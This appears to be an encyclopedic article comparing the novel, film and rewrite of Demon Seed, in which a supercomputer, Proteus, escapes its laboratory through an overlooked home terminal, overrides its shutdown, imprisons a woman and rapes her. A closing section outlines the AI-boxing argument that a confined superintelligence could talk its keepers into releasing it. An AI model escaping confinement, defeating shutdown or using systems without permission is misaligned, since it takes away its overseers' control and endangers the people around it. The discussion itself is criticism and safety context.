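# Demon Seed and its computer Proteus IV: the 1973 novel, the 1977 film and the 1997 rewrite

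## What is Demon Seed, and what is Proteus IV?

Demon Seed is an American science-fiction horror story about Proteus, a research supercomputer that wants a body. Proteus gets into a house where a computer runs the locks, heating, cameras and appliances, and it imprisons Susan, the woman who lives there. It sets out to make her pregnant against her will so that it can put its mind into the child and live as a human being. Dean Koontz first told the story in a 1973 paperback novel. Donald Cammell filmed it in 1977 with Julie Christie as Susan and Robert Vaughn, uncredited, as the voice of Proteus, and Koontz rewrote the whole book in 1997. What Proteus does to Susan in the 1973 novel and the film is rape, and most critics call it that. The versions share little beyond the premise. Susan's surname, work and past change, as do the tools Proteus uses and the ending.

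### The three versions

Koontz wrote the novel in 1972 and called it *House of Night*. Bantam published it under its present title in June 1973, as a paperback of 182 pages priced at 95 cents, according to Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed*, part of a bibliography for collectors. Koontz was 27 and worked very fast. The first Koontz novel, *Star Quest*, had come out in 1968, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Koontz, Dean R* counts at least twenty more science-fiction novels in the half-decade after it. The Bedlam Files' *Demon Seed novel movie and rewrite*, a comparison by a critic who has read the 1973 text, puts the total at ten novels in 1972 and six in 1973. Fame as a writer of bestselling horror and suspense came later. Koontz (2010), in *DEMON SEED From the Author*, recalled being "stunningly, breathtakingly ignorant" at the time, and placed the book among "my last two SF novels".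 (The second claim is a little off: the Encyclopedia lists three more from 1975, two of them under pen names.)

The film, an MGM production that runs about 94 minutes, opened in April 1977, but sources disagree about the day. Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed (Film)* gives 8 April as the release date, while the *Los Angeles Times* reviewed the film on 1 April and the *New York Times* on 9 April, so it may have opened in different cities a week apart.

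Cammell was 43 and had directed only once before. Parkin (1996), in *Donald Cammell*, an obituary for *The Independent*, described him as a fashionable London portrait painter who found the work restrictive and turned to screenwriting. He was known for *Performance* (1970), co-directed with Nicolas Roeg, in which a gangster hides in the house of a reclusive rock star until the two men's identities begin to merge. *Vice Versa*, in The Village Voice, describes Demon Seed as something Cammell "took as a job". Kimberly Lindbergs, in TCM's *Demon Seed*, agrees that money was a motive but adds that the subject greatly interested him. That seems believable, since *Performance* had already dealt with confinement in a house and merging identities. Still, Chang (1996), who surveyed Cammell's work in *Film Comment*, judged Demon Seed "easily the least Cammellian" of his four features.

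According to the Collecting Koontz entry for the revised edition, Berkley published the rewrite in July 1997, and the American paperback has 301 pages. Koontz had found the technology in the original dated and thought the book was more an idea than a novel. The rewrite has since replaced the original in print, and copies of the 1973 text are hard to find, so most people who say they have read *Demon Seed* have read the 1997 version. Audible's 2022 recording, *Demon Seed with Short Story, "Friend of Man and Woman"*, includes that story, a late sequel to the novel.

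### Who is who

The film calls the machine Proteus IV, with the numeral. An essay on the University of Southern California's Scalar platform, *Demon Seed (1977)*, describes it as an "artificial brain" whose processor is part organic and part electronic, a hybrid design that makes it conscious. Its builders feed it the sum of human knowledge, and within days it has worked out a treatment for leukaemia. According to a line of dialogue quoted in Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *A chilling prescient and deceptively complex sci-fi thriller of a film* (2021), Proteus IV is about to "make obsolete many of the functions of the human brain".

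Alex Harris (Fritz Weaver) designed Proteus IV for corporate sponsors at an institute belonging to a company called ICON. He has also automated the family home, and has become so absorbed in computers that his marriage to Susan is ending. Susan is a child psychologist, and one of her patients, a girl named Amy, matters later in the plot. Walter Gabler (Gerrit Graham), Alex's colleague, comes to the house to check on Susan. Before Proteus arrives, the house already has a computer called Alfred, which responds to spoken orders, and a simple robot called Joshua, a mechanical arm on a motorised wheelchair. Neither has a will of its own, and Frame Rated describes Proteus taking control of both.

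Few of these names go back to 1973. Valerie Broege, in an essay that Collecting Koontz quotes, calls the first Susan "Susan Abramson". The husband also appears to be an addition, since Moria Reviews' *Demon Seed (1977)* says the book takes place wholly inside the house, with the woman and the computer as its only characters. That can't be quite right, because The Bedlam Files mentions a male visitor whom Proteus crushes to death, but it suggests that the original had few characters. The Bedlam Files describes Proteus as the computer that runs the mansion, whereas Broege says that Susan has a home computer designed as a kind of "father-lover", and that Proteus, an experimental machine from outside, takes it over. Broege's account is probably the one to trust, because it is more specific and matches the arrangement in both later versions.

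Mawr Gorshin's *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* (2025) is the fullest guide to the names in the 1997 rewrite. Koontz brought Susan and Alex Harris and the name Alfred into the rewrite, and dropped Gabler. Steve Calvert's *Book Review* explains that the computer's official name is now Adam Two, but it prefers "Proteus". It comes out of the Prometheus Project, which may be why Koontz calls the computer "Prometheus" throughout his 2010 essay.

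| | 1973 novel | 1977 film | 1997 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Proteus | Proteus IV | Adam Two, or Proteus |
| The woman | Susan Abramson, a recluse in an inherited mansion | Susan Harris, a child psychologist | Susan Harris, a recluse who designs virtual-reality games |
| Its maker | No counterpart in critics' accounts | Alex Harris, her estranged husband | Alex Harris, her former husband |
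| The house computer | A "father-lover" | Alfred | Alfred, which Susan named after her father |
| What Proteus uses as hands | Pseudopods (metal tentacles) | Joshua, then a folding metal polyhedron | Shenk, a man under its control |
| The man who dies in the house | A visitor | Walter Gabler | Fritz Arling, the major-domo |
| Point of view | Susan and Proteus in alternating chapters | No narrator | Proteus alone |

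### What a computer was in the 1970s

Much of the plot depends on the terminal, which has since disappeared from everyday life. Around 1970 a computer usually meant a mainframe, which cost about a million dollars and filled an air-conditioned room at a company, university or military site. Specialist operators fed it jobs on punched cards or magnetic tape. RetroTechnology points out that few people ever saw one.

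Those who did use a computer directly often did so remotely through time-sharing, which let many people log in to one machine at once over telephone lines. Each user had a terminal, which was at first a kind of electric typewriter and from the late 1960s increasingly a screen with a keyboard. Computer History Museum's *Many People, One System* compares the layout to a hub with spokes. Time-sharing worked because most tasks are small and a computer is far quicker than a person typing. The machine could switch between users so rapidly that each seemed to have it to themselves, as Computer History Museum's *The Virtues of Sharing* explains. IBM's *Time sharing* describes dozens of people working on one mainframe in the 1960s, often unaware of one another. About 150 American businesses eventually sold the service, according to Quartz's *Amazon and Microsoft’s cloud computing dates back fifty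 years*.

The film's story depends on this arrangement. Proteus IV is a very large machine that stays at the institute. According to the *Demon Seed* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, its makers shut down its terminals when it begins to refuse orders, but they miss one in the basement of Alex Harris's house. Proteus uses that terminal to reach a person.

In 1972, the year Koontz wrote the novel, the Government of Canada published a study of how the public might receive in-home computer services, which it treated as a future possibility. The same year, Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, announced in *Rolling Stone* that "computers are coming to the people". Terminals remained expensive, though, and CompuServe, an American time-sharing company, did not begin offering services to home users until around 1979. By the early 1980s, when *Time* magazine ran *The Computer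 Moves In*, nearly 80% of Americans in its poll expected home computers to become as common as television sets in the fairly near future.

Koontz remembers that some critics in 1977 thought the film ridiculous because a pioneer of artificial intelligence might have a computer in the laboratory, but never at home. He names none of them, and the critic at The Bedlam Files links the same complaint to the 1973 novel. The objection is only partly right. A scientist could have had a terminal at home using equipment already on sale, but Alfred, a computer that belongs to the house and runs all of it, was the speculative part.

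Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found that 92% of adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers. Some 37% thought that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, down from 54% in a 1971 survey by *Time* and AFIPS, a federation of computing societies. The later survey was small, with 300 adults and 543 young people, and the two may have sampled different kinds of people, which could explain part of the fall. A quarter of the adults in Creative Computing's survey believed computers were beyond the typical person's understanding. Perhaps most relevant to Demon Seed, four in five adults agreed that computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. They knew computers as inescapable, rather boring machines that sent out bills, and had met nothing like a machine with wishes of its own.

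### What an automated house could do

Alfred pours Alex Harris's usual drink, plays favourite music, answers when spoken to and watches the rooms through cameras. A character calls the house "more secure than Fort Knox". Real houses of the period could do almost none of this. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Demon Seed* describes two attempts. The first, which it dates to 1963, was an automated kitchen from Honeywell, which made all the appliances and put them under one central control. It did not sell. The second was X10, a 1975 standard that let devices from different makers work together by sending signals along the house's electrical wiring. This was a sensible approach before wifi, but power lines are electrically noisy and commands often failed to arrive, so X10 was too unreliable to catch on. On this account, the automated house became a practical product only with cheap wireless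 networks, and the first such product on the market was the Nest thermostat of 2010.

The house that becomes a prison in Demon Seed was entirely fictional in 1973 and almost entirely so in 1977. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) had already shown people made helpless by their reliance on machinery, and in Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950) a house continues its chores after a nuclear war has killed its owners. Robotics Through Science Fiction credits Koontz with a different idea, a house that is intelligent enough to be malevolent and wants to keep its occupant inside.

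### The earlier works critics compare it with

Critics usually compare the film with two others about disobedient computers. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills all but one of the crew. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the nuclear missiles under its control to rule mankind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites both as examples of a "time-honoured tradition" of machines that refuse instructions, and Moria Reviews complains that the film's laboratory scenes repeat every cliché the two had established. The complaint is fair to those scenes but applies to little else in the story, because Proteus wants to be human and neither HAL nor Colossus does. The film also resembles *2001* visually, and Chang likens the long impregnation sequence to the hallucinatory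 journey near the end of Kubrick's film.

Critics usually compare the pregnancy to the one in Roman Polanski's *Rosemary's Baby* (1968), in which a husband lets a circle of Satanists use his wife to bear the devil's child. Andrew Grant Jackson, in a passage that Collecting Koontz reproduces, writes that Koontz "riffed off" the film's premise. The film came out five years before the novel, and both stories have a wife at home, a father who is not human, and a child others have planned for her. But Koontz's essay about the book never mentions the film, so its influence is the critics' inference.

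The film has an odder link with *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC serial by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, because Julie Christie starred in both. In the serial, an unknown intelligence in space broadcasts instructions that a computer on Earth uses to create a woman, Andromeda, who grows at inhuman speed in an artificial womb. Andromeda was Christie's breakthrough role. Sixteen years later, in *Demon Seed*, she played a woman whom a computer forces to give birth to its child. Stephen R. Bissette, a horror historian whom *Collecting Koontz* also quotes, finds the coincidence "disturbing and fascinating".

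## What happens in Koontz's 1973 novel?

The 1973 novel is set in 1995. Susan Abramson, a rich divorced woman, lives alone in a mansion she inherited and rarely leaves. A computer runs the house and looks after her. Proteus, an experimental machine at a nearby university, takes over that computer, locks Susan in, rapes her and makes her pregnant twice.

Few people have written about this version at length. The critic at The Bedlam Files gives the fullest account of the plot. Valerie Broege's one-paragraph summary, which Collecting Koontz reprints, adds some details. The two accounts disagree about how Susan gets away.

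### Susan Abramson and her house

Susan's father died when she was a child, and an uncle sexually abused her during the same period. (In the 1997 rewrite, the abuser is her father.) The critic at The Bedlam Files says the abuse made her afraid of men, and that this fear led her to retreat into the mansion. On TV Tropes, a website where fans catalogue storytelling devices, a contributor comparing the two novels calls the Susan of the 1973 novel paranoid and "borderline agoraphobic".

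Broege calls the house computer a "father-lover" in "Technology and Sexuality in Science Fiction", an essay on erotic relations between people and machines. The computer's makers designed it to produce feelings of "security, happiness, and reliance" in Susan. Broege does not develop the phrase "father-lover", but it fits Susan's history closely. Her father is dead, her uncle abused her and her marriage failed. The computer offers her a father's protection and a lover's attention without a man in the house.

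If that is right, Susan depends on a machine before the story begins, because someone designed it to make her dependent. Proteus then doesn't need to win her trust, since it takes over a machine she already trusts. It also gets in through the machine that was supposed to keep men out, and Broege notes that Koontz gives Proteus "a masculine psyche".

Broege and a commenter at 366 Weird Movies who knows the novel both describe Proteus as breaking into Susan's home system. The commenter calls Proteus a "home invader/rapist" and says Susan becomes its victim mainly because it was able to get in. The critic at The Bedlam Files instead describes Proteus as the house computer itself, which would make this a story of betrayal by a protector rather than a break-in.

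### How Proteus takes control

Susan first notices that the house computer is behaving erratically. Proteus soon explains that it is becoming conscious and means to use her to bear a new race of humans with something of the computer in them. It then seals every door and window through the house computer, which it has taken over and which already controls them.

Proteus can confine Susan with locks, but to touch her it uses pseudopods, metal tentacles named after the temporary limbs that an amoeba pushes out of its body. Broege describes one as "amorphous-alloy", which suggests that Koontz imagined a metal with no fixed shape. Proteus uses the pseudopods to perform invasive physical tests on Susan to see whether she can bear a child. The critic at The Bedlam Files finds the tests "creepily sexual" and the tentacles plainly phallic. Later Proteus uses a pseudopod to rape Susan.

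Proteus also kills with them, crushing a man to death in front of Susan when he comes to the house. According to the contributor at TV Tropes, he is an unwanted admirer who has been stalking her for weeks and has come to harass her. He is a clever choice of victim because, for a moment, Proteus could pass for the protector that the house computer was supposed to be. But Proteus also watches Susan and won't leave her alone, and it has gone much further than he did.

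Finally, Proteus manipulates Susan's mind. It uses hypnotic suggestion to make her undress and masturbate in front of it every night. It also uses subliminal messages, which are too faint or too brief for a person to notice. A machine that controls all the equipment in a house would be well placed to try both techniques, although neither is nearly as powerful in reality. Once Proteus can plant wishes in Susan, nothing she appears to want while she is its prisoner can be taken as evidence of her own wishes.

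### The two pregnancies

The first impregnation comes about halfway through the book. The critic at The Bedlam Files calls it gruesome but adds that it "isn't entirely unpleasant for either party", citing Proteus's boast that it gave Susan pleasure. Proteus is the rapist, so its boast is weak evidence. But Broege also reports Susan's pleasure, as a plain event of the plot, so Koontz probably meant the reader to believe it. Even so, a physical response is not consent, and Susan is a prisoner throughout.

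Proteus wants a son and, according to Broege, plans to implant its knowledge and personality in a being of flesh and blood. The critic at The Bedlam Files mentions a new race, and the son would presumably be its first member.

Early in the pregnancy Susan dreams that "her belly split open, like an eggshell" and that something dark and formless climbed out. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups *Demon Seed* with *Beastchild* (1970) as early Koontz novels about monstrous children, whom it connects with horror at "the potential aliens beneath the human skin". Susan's dream is a very direct example of that horror. Koontz seems to have spent much of the book on the pregnancy, since a Goodreads reviewer who first read it in the early 1980s complains that the rewrite hurries through most of that period.

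Susan miscarries. By this time Proteus has become infatuated with her, and the loss increases its desire. It makes her pregnant again, this time so that the child will give it a body with which it can have sex with her.

This change badly undermines Proteus's account of itself. A machine that wanted to found a new race, or to learn what it is like to have a body, could at least claim a purpose beyond Susan. In the second pregnancy, the child is a means of reaching her. The plan would also make her abuser a member of her family, as her uncle was. None of the book's critics mentions this parallel, and it is hard to tell whether Koontz, who wrote the book quickly, intended it.

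### How Susan gets out

Accounts differ on who frees Susan from Proteus. Broege says she "finally manages to damage him sufficiently to free herself from his grip", but the critic at The Bedlam Files credits somebody else, describing a happy ending with an "altogether implausible last-minute rescue".

Both accounts could be true if Susan disables Proteus and help then arrives. The Goodreads reader who knew the book in the 1980s remembers Susan confronting Proteus more physically than she does in the rewrite, which favours Broege's account. A TV Tropes contributor writes that Susan pretends to comply and then pulls the plug, but does not say in which version, so the entry may not describe the 1973 novel.

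Opinions of the ending differ as well. The critic at The Bedlam Files thinks Koontz tacked it on. Another Goodreads reader, who read both novels in 2022, loved the original ending and thought the rewrite's was nowhere near as good.

Koontz also supplies a moral, which is that men were so busy with their petty differences of race and philosophy that they overlooked the machine, "the much larger threat which had grown behind them". The critic at The Bedlam Files sees in this the preachiness of Koontz's later books. The moral fits the story rather badly. Quarrels over race and philosophy have nothing to do with what happens to Susan, and a warning about machines in general leaves out most of what is frightening in the book, where the machine behaves like a violent and possessive man.

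### Susan's chapters and Proteus's reports

The novel alternates between chapters that follow Susan and reports by Proteus, her captor. Judging by the passages that critics quote, Koontz wrote Susan's chapters in the third person and Proteus's reports in the first.

This gives Proteus an advantage, because people tend to go along with a narrator who explains things patiently. Proteus explains a great deal, and at one point, according to the critic at The Bedlam Files, it delivers a scholarly lecture on its own very uncomputerlike behaviour. It also believes that it loves Susan. A reader who had only the reports might take the story for an unhappy romance. Even Broege, who sees clearly what happens, describes it in these terms when she writes that "unfortunately for Proteus, his love is not reciprocated".

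Susan's chapters counter this, because a reader who has just seen her imprisonment from her side can compare what Proteus says with what it does. It calls its feelings love while it keeps the doors sealed. The reader's sympathy therefore stays mostly with Susan, and the reports show how an abuser might explain himself. The drawback of the reports is that Proteus, as Broege notes, enjoys looking at Susan naked, and its descriptions of her make the reader look at her in the same way.

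The commenter at 366 Weird Movies compares the book to a science-fiction version of *The Collector*, John Fowles's 1963 novel about a clerk who kidnaps a young woman and keeps her in a cellar. The comparison also suits the narration, since Fowles too tells the story from both sides. Unlike Susan, though, Fowles's prisoner keeps a diary, which lets her argue with her captor in her own words.

The critic at The Bedlam Files dislikes the reports and suspects that Koontz put them in to excuse a ridiculous plot. But the Goodreads reader who compared the two novels seems to prefer the 1973 balance between the two sides. This reader finds the 1973 text claustrophobic and somewhat ambiguous, and thinks the rewrite loses its suspense because Proteus announces its motives from the start. The same reader wishes that Koontz had built up the horror more slowly, as Alfred Hitchcock did, and had made more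 of Susan's uncertainty about what is real. That criticism is fair, because Susan is a traumatised woman under hypnosis and Koontz could have done far more with the possibility that she cannot trust her own mind.

A third Goodreads reader goes further, reading the 1973 novel as a satire on how men objectify and abuse women, and says most readers missed this at the time. The book offers some support for this reading, since Proteus kills a stalker while behaving like one and talks about love while keeping a prisoner. But Koontz recalls that the first version "contained no humor". Satire doesn't need jokes, but Koontz never suggests in his essay that he was aiming at men's attitudes when he wrote that version. The satire is much plainer in the 1997 rewrite, and people who know both books may be reading it back into the first.

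### Defiance and submission

The main complaint about Susan is that she has no consistent character. The critic at The Bedlam Files says she is assertive and submissive by turns, "depending on the dictates of the narrative", and blames the speed at which Koontz wrote.

Other readers remember Susan differently. The TV Tropes contributor describes a frightened recluse who steadily grows stronger during her captivity and ends up openly defiant. The Goodreads reader who first read the book in the early 1980s recalls her as much more passive than the Susan of the 1997 rewrite, and thinks feminists would be right to object. These two also disagree about Proteus. The TV Tropes contributor says it starts out milder than in the rewrite and grows more abusive, while the Goodreads reader believes it was far more aggressive in the original. The TV Tropes account probably deserves more weight, because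 the Goodreads reader is relying on a memory from high school, nearly forty years old.

In Koontz's defence, Proteus controls Susan through hypnosis and subliminal suggestion, which explains some of her submission. Real prisoners also alternate between giving in and resisting, often because giving in is the safest thing to do that day. But this defence only works if readers can tell whether Susan is giving in because of a planted wish, calculation or exhaustion. The critic at The Bedlam Files knew about the hypnosis and still found the changes arbitrary, which suggests that Koontz did not make the reasons clear.

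### How House of Night became Demon Seed

Koontz wrote the book when he wanted to leave science fiction for suspense. He told Publishers Weekly in *The Long Journey of Dean Koontz* (1998) that in 1972 he read 34 suspense novels by John D. MacDonald in 30 days, "and then all I wanted to be was a suspense writer". Money was short, and his wife, Gerda, had offered to support him for five years while he tried to establish himself. In an autobiographical sketch from the period, quoted in Collecting Koontz, he wrote that "[t]imes have gotten rough again" and described *House of Night* as "another experimental sf novel" that he had just finished and was trying to sell.

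The sketch also describes pornography as a market that had collapsed and that Koontz could no longer stand writing for. The critic at The Bedlam Files connects the sexual content of *Demon Seed* with erotic novels that Koontz is said to have written under other names. The connection is plausible and would help explain why the book dwells on Susan's body in a way its defenders find awkward.

Bantam bought the novel, but nobody there liked the title, *House of Night*. Koontz recalls that the publisher thought it sounded like a gothic romance. The editor, Alan Ravage, who had come to Bantam from *Playboy*, thought it sounded like a novel about a brothel. The publisher's comparison was reasonable, since gothic romances are usually about a frightened woman shut up in a great house, and Koontz had been writing them as Deanna Dwyer since about 1971.

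In the 2010 essay, Koontz said he could not remember where the new title came from, but in a Facebook post that Collecting Koontz reproduces, he wrote that the editor thought *Demon Seed* "sounded less risqué". The new title shifted attention from the house to the child and referred to a demon, although there is none in the story.

A Publishers Weekly interviewer reported that Koontz was getting close to $6 million per book by 1998, and that Bantam had paid less than a thousandth of that for *Demon Seed* and an earlier novel, *The Flesh in the Furnace*. That puts the price of *Demon Seed* below $6,000.

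Some critics look for the source of the book in Koontz's childhood. He grew up poor, with a violent, alcoholic father. He told an interviewer that his father was a sociopath and that books were an escape from "that awful house". McFarland's description of its 2023 essay collection, *The Early Thrillers of Dean Koontz*, calls autobiography a central element of his fiction and lists *Demon Seed* among the early works that deserve study. An essay in the collection by Patricia W. Julius is about child abuse in his thrillers. In his own essay about the novel, Koontz does not link his childhood to Susan, who was harmed as a child and cannot make a house safe. The similarity is easy to see, but many thriller writers with happier childhoods have used the same material.

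### Reviews of the 1973 text

The first edition attracted very little notice. Richard E. Geis's magazine *The Alien Critic* listed it among the books received. In May 1977, Geis's *Science Fiction Review* ran a short notice that wrongly called the book a "novelization" of the film, and corrected the error in its next issue. The mistake is understandable, because Bantam had reissued the book that April with photographs from the film on both covers. This edition sold nearly two million copies.

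Later readers who have found a copy tend to like it, with reservations. Reading by Pub Light's *Demon Seed by Dean Koontz* (2016), a short review of the 1977 paperback, calls it "focused and entertaining" and ranks it among Koontz's better books. The Goodreads reader who compared the two novels gave the original 3.8 stars and the rewrite 3.3. The critic at The Bedlam Files dislikes nearly everything about the execution, including the uneven prose, but still considers the 1973 text the definitive version because it is so strange and audacious.

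The harshest of these judgements comes from a Goodreads reviewer writing in Spanish, who found the opening promising and saw Proteus as a more twisted relative of HAL. The reviewer thought the book then suddenly came to revolve entirely around the machine's fantasies, which were so repetitive that they became hard to stomach. The reviewer preferred the film, which kept the premise and dropped much of the rest.

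## How does the film's Proteus get out of the laboratory?

Proteus IV gets out through a terminal in the basement of Alex Harris's house. Alex has already refused its request for a terminal, but nobody has made sure that the one at his home is out of use. The escape comes early in the film, and more than four weeks pass before anyone at the institute works out what has happened.

### What Proteus is made of

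The film begins with Alex dictating into a recorder that his team installed the last module of Proteus IV at 5:18 that morning. ICON's Institute for Data Analysis has been building the machine for eight years, under what Sci-Fi Film Fiesta quotes as "paranoid security".

Alex tells the sponsors that Proteus is "the first true synthetic cortex", an artificial brain that programs itself and pursues goals. Its insides are an organic "quasi-neural matrix of synthetic RNA molecules". The molecules grow and form their own connections, which is how Proteus learns. Cells use RNA to carry genetic instructions. In the 1960s some researchers suspected that it stored memories too, and that largely discredited idea may have inspired the screenwriters. Proteus's memory is closer to ordinary hardware. It uses holographic data banks that Alex says could hold a dozen Libraries of Congress, and Proteus never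 forgets anything it sees or hears. Alex denies that it is alive, though Sci-Fi Film Fiesta doubts that he is sure.

In *From Star Trek to Siri*, a dissertation on talking computers in film and television, Faber (2013) describes the machine as clusters of green tubes fixed to enormous steel globes. Faber compares it to the Cray-1, a supercomputer from a private laboratory, with coolant that ran through steel pipes like blood. The comparison makes Proteus easier to picture, but the Cray-1 seems unlikely to have directly influenced the film, because MGM shot it in the summer of 1976, months after the first Cray-1 reached a customer.

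The staff are supposed to keep Proteus shut in, but they have built a comfortable separate room for talking to it, with a carpet, sofas and East Asian furnishings. Proteus appears there as shifting patterns on a wall-sized screen. Frame Rated contrasts this room with the bare laboratories around it and likens the columns that house the processors to the pillars of a cathedral.

### Who pays for it, and what they want

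ICON is a private research company, and several sponsors fund Proteus. Frame Rated lists mining companies, financial corporations and the military. Pynadath (2008), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous column on the University of Southern California's website, mentions a multibillion-dollar contract from the Defense Department. In return, the sponsors get 80% of the machine's time. Alex has a guarantee that the other 20% will go to pure research.

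Alex seems to equate research with medicine. His and Susan's daughter died of leukaemia, and he tells Susan that the death is the reason for his work. So one of Proteus's first two problems is leukaemia. The other is how to mine metals from the sea floor.

Proteus solves the first in "91 hours of pure theory", without any experiments. (Faber says the cure came overnight, but 91 hours is just under four days.) The treatment is an antigen, a substance that triggers an immune response, so it presumably works by making the immune system attack the cancer. A real treatment would then need years of laboratory work and trials in patients, but the film considers the problem solved, and one manager immediately asks whether anyone is taking steps to patent the cure.

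The visitors also want to hear Proteus speak. They find a linguist, played by Lisa Lu, reading to it about China's First Emperor, who tried to erase the history that came before him. Alex asks Proteus what it thinks of the story. According to an archived plot summary from 2008, Proteus answers and then begins to theorise on its own, and the linguist becomes agitated and shuts the system down. The staff have now seen Proteus go beyond its instructions, and they respond only by turning it off for the day.

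A short article about Proteus appears in a newspaper the next day. Alex takes it as ICON's signal to banks and the military that the machine is for sale. After eight years of secrecy, the company starts advertising as soon as it has something valuable. Alex can only remind his colleagues of the promised 20%.

### The request for a terminal

That same day Proteus asks to speak to Alex, who is surprised because people are supposed to start the conversations. Proteus has received the request for a programme to mine the ocean floor and wants to know what the metals are for. Alex replies that it can't expect everyone to explain their requests. He says it was built to answer questions and shouldn't ask them or make judgements of its own.

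This is a strange thing to tell a machine that Alex has just advertised as goal-oriented and self-programming. He wants it to have the initiative to find a treatment nobody has thought of, but not to think beyond its task. The film never suggests that anyone at ICON knows how to build a machine that does both. They rely on Proteus accepting its place, and it plainly doesn't. It tells Alex that reason is the only emotion he has allowed it, and that its mind was not "designed for mindless labor".

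Proteus then asks for private use of a terminal so that it can study man, "his isometric body and his glass-jaw mind". (The phrase is unflattering, since a boxer with a glass jaw is easily knocked out.) Alex says no terminal is free. Proteus answers with the best-known line in the film: "Dr Harris, when are you going to let me out of this box?"

Alex switches Proteus off and leaves. Proteus then turns itself back on and says to the empty room, "There is a terminal available, Dr. Harris."

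### Where the confinement fails

The available terminal is in Alex's laboratory, in the basement of the house he is moving out of. Frame Rated calls it Proteus's only connection with the outside world. A man in his job could plausibly have had one, and Faber mentions a 1970 article in *Life* about a doctor who used one to consult medical records. But it gives ICON's computer, the most secret in the country, a line into a private house, presumably because its designer liked to work at home.

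It is less clear why this terminal was open. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and Moria Reviews both attribute it to an oversight. But the 2008 plot summary, which goes through the opening scene by scene, says that Alex telephones his colleague Walter Gabler on the first day and asks him to shut the terminal down. If that is right, Alex did remember the terminal, but either Walter never shut it down or he did so in a way that Proteus could undo, and Alex did not check. Alex would also have believed what he said when he told Proteus that no terminal was free. This version makes him less foolish and the failure more ordinary, since many security lapses begin when someone gives an instruction and assumes it was carried out.

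The second weakness is the off switch. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta says that Alex turns off the communications link, while the 2008 summary says he shuts down the computer itself. If he closed only the link, Proteus kept running and reopened it. If he shut down the computer, some part of it must have stayed on and controlled the rest, because a machine with no power cannot turn itself on. In both cases, Proteus can override the switch, but Alex goes home believing it can't.

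Proteus attracts little attention on its first night in the house. The terminal in the basement comes on, followed by the rest of the equipment, and an alarm wakes Susan, but Alfred, the house computer, tells her that nothing is wrong. In the morning her coffee comes with cream, though Alfred is programmed to serve it without, and she telephones Walter. He tells her that the house system is a preprogrammed gadget that "doesn't decide things", which was true until Proteus took it over. Walter is one of the few people who know that Proteus is running at the institute, that it can make decisions, and that a line connects it to the house, but the wrong coffee seems too trivial for him to make the connection.

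He does come to the house later, and leaves only half convinced when a faked image of Susan tells him that all is well. When he comes back, Proteus kills him. He has been dead for about four weeks, the length of Susan's pregnancy, when Alex thinks of the terminal. None of the detailed plot summaries mentions anyone at ICON looking for him during that time.

Some critics find this implausible. DVD Talk asks why Susan can't just unplug the terminal, and where Proteus got the hospital equipment it uses in the basement, since early scenes show only a laser, some scraps of metal and robotic arms. The Dissolve's *Part Eight*, an essay on science-fiction computers of the 1970s, quotes Richard Schickel's complaint in *Time* that one could drive a dozen Proteuses through the holes in the plot, and agrees with him. The question about the equipment is a good one. The objection about the plug is weaker,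 because once Proteus controls the locks and Joshua, the robot arm, Susan would have to get past both to reach the plug, though Walter could easily have pulled it a day earlier.

### How the sponsors come to fear it

In the two scene-by-scene accounts of the film, Proteus escapes before it refuses an order. It has only questioned the mining programme when it takes over the house, and it refuses outright later, while holding Susan prisoner. The cue titles on the soundtrack album fit this order, with "Proteus Requests" and "Your Phone is Out" coming before "Rape of the Earth". Many summaries, including those in Frame Rated and the Encyclopedia, instead say that Proteus refuses an order, its makers move to shut it down, and it then escapes.

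The order of events changes why Proteus escapes. In the common version, it escapes to save its life. In the film as those accounts describe it, nobody has threatened Proteus with anything worse than dull work, and it escapes because it wants to study people and Alex has refused to let it.

Proteus is at its most sympathetic when it refuses to help mine the sea floor. It says the mining would mean "the destruction of a thousand billion sea creatures" to satisfy man's appetite for metal, and calls this insane. (Frame Rated quotes a smaller figure, "thousands of millions".) Proteus tells the sponsors that they care about the cobalt market and manganese futures, whereas it cares about the future of their seashores, deserts and children. Then it says, "I refuse to assist you in your rape of the Earth." Sci-Fi Film Fiesta admits to siding with Proteus for a moment, before remembering what it is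 doing to Susan. The screenwriters must have chosen the word "rape" with her in mind. The men from ICON don't know, as they listen, that Proteus has already strapped her down and examined her by force.

Pynadath thinks the speech was a tactical mistake, and that a more pragmatic machine would have done the minimum the contract required and spent the remaining time on its own projects. This works as a joke about office life, and it also highlights something odd about Proteus. It hides the terminal, the prisoner and the pregnancy for weeks, but it will not pretend to agree with people it thinks are wrong, and this honesty turns its owners against it.

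The staff still do not act at once. Their concern grows over the following weeks and reaches a breaking point when they discover that Proteus has been using an array of telescopes without permission. It wanted pictures of distant galaxies to show Susan, but the staff cannot know that. (The telescopes also make it hard to believe that the basement terminal was its only way out, unless Proteus reached them through it.) The staff begin to guess that Proteus might next take over the communications satellite Telstar and put itself on television, or get into a hydrogen bomb. Pynadath writes as if Proteus does take over the satellite, but in the dialogue that Sci-Fi Film Fiesta quotes, this is only a fear. The speaker then thinks of something "worse still, and a bit more likely", which is that Proteus might tell everyone the truth about everything.

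The sponsors put up with a machine that questioned its orders and restarted itself, and they decide to shut it down only when it has cost them the mining programme and might embarrass them. Proteus understands this. "The men who own me are at last admitting their fear of me," it says, in a line that the podcast The Next Reel uses to introduce its episode on the film. Alex finally realises that Proteus could have been using the terminal at his house and hurries there, but by then Susan has given birth.

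### The AI confinement argument

Since the 2000s, writers on AI safety have argued about whether people could safely keep a very intelligent machine in a "box", cut off from the world except for a narrow channel such as a text screen. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already asked readers to imagine being locked in their home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge suggested that, over the years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

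The best-known version of the argument is similar. A boxed machine is useful only if it can tell people things, so somebody has to read what it writes, and what it writes may influence them. If the machine understands people much better than they understand it, it will eventually find a promise, a threat or an argument that gets one of its keepers to let it out. Locks can't prevent this, because the keepers can open them.

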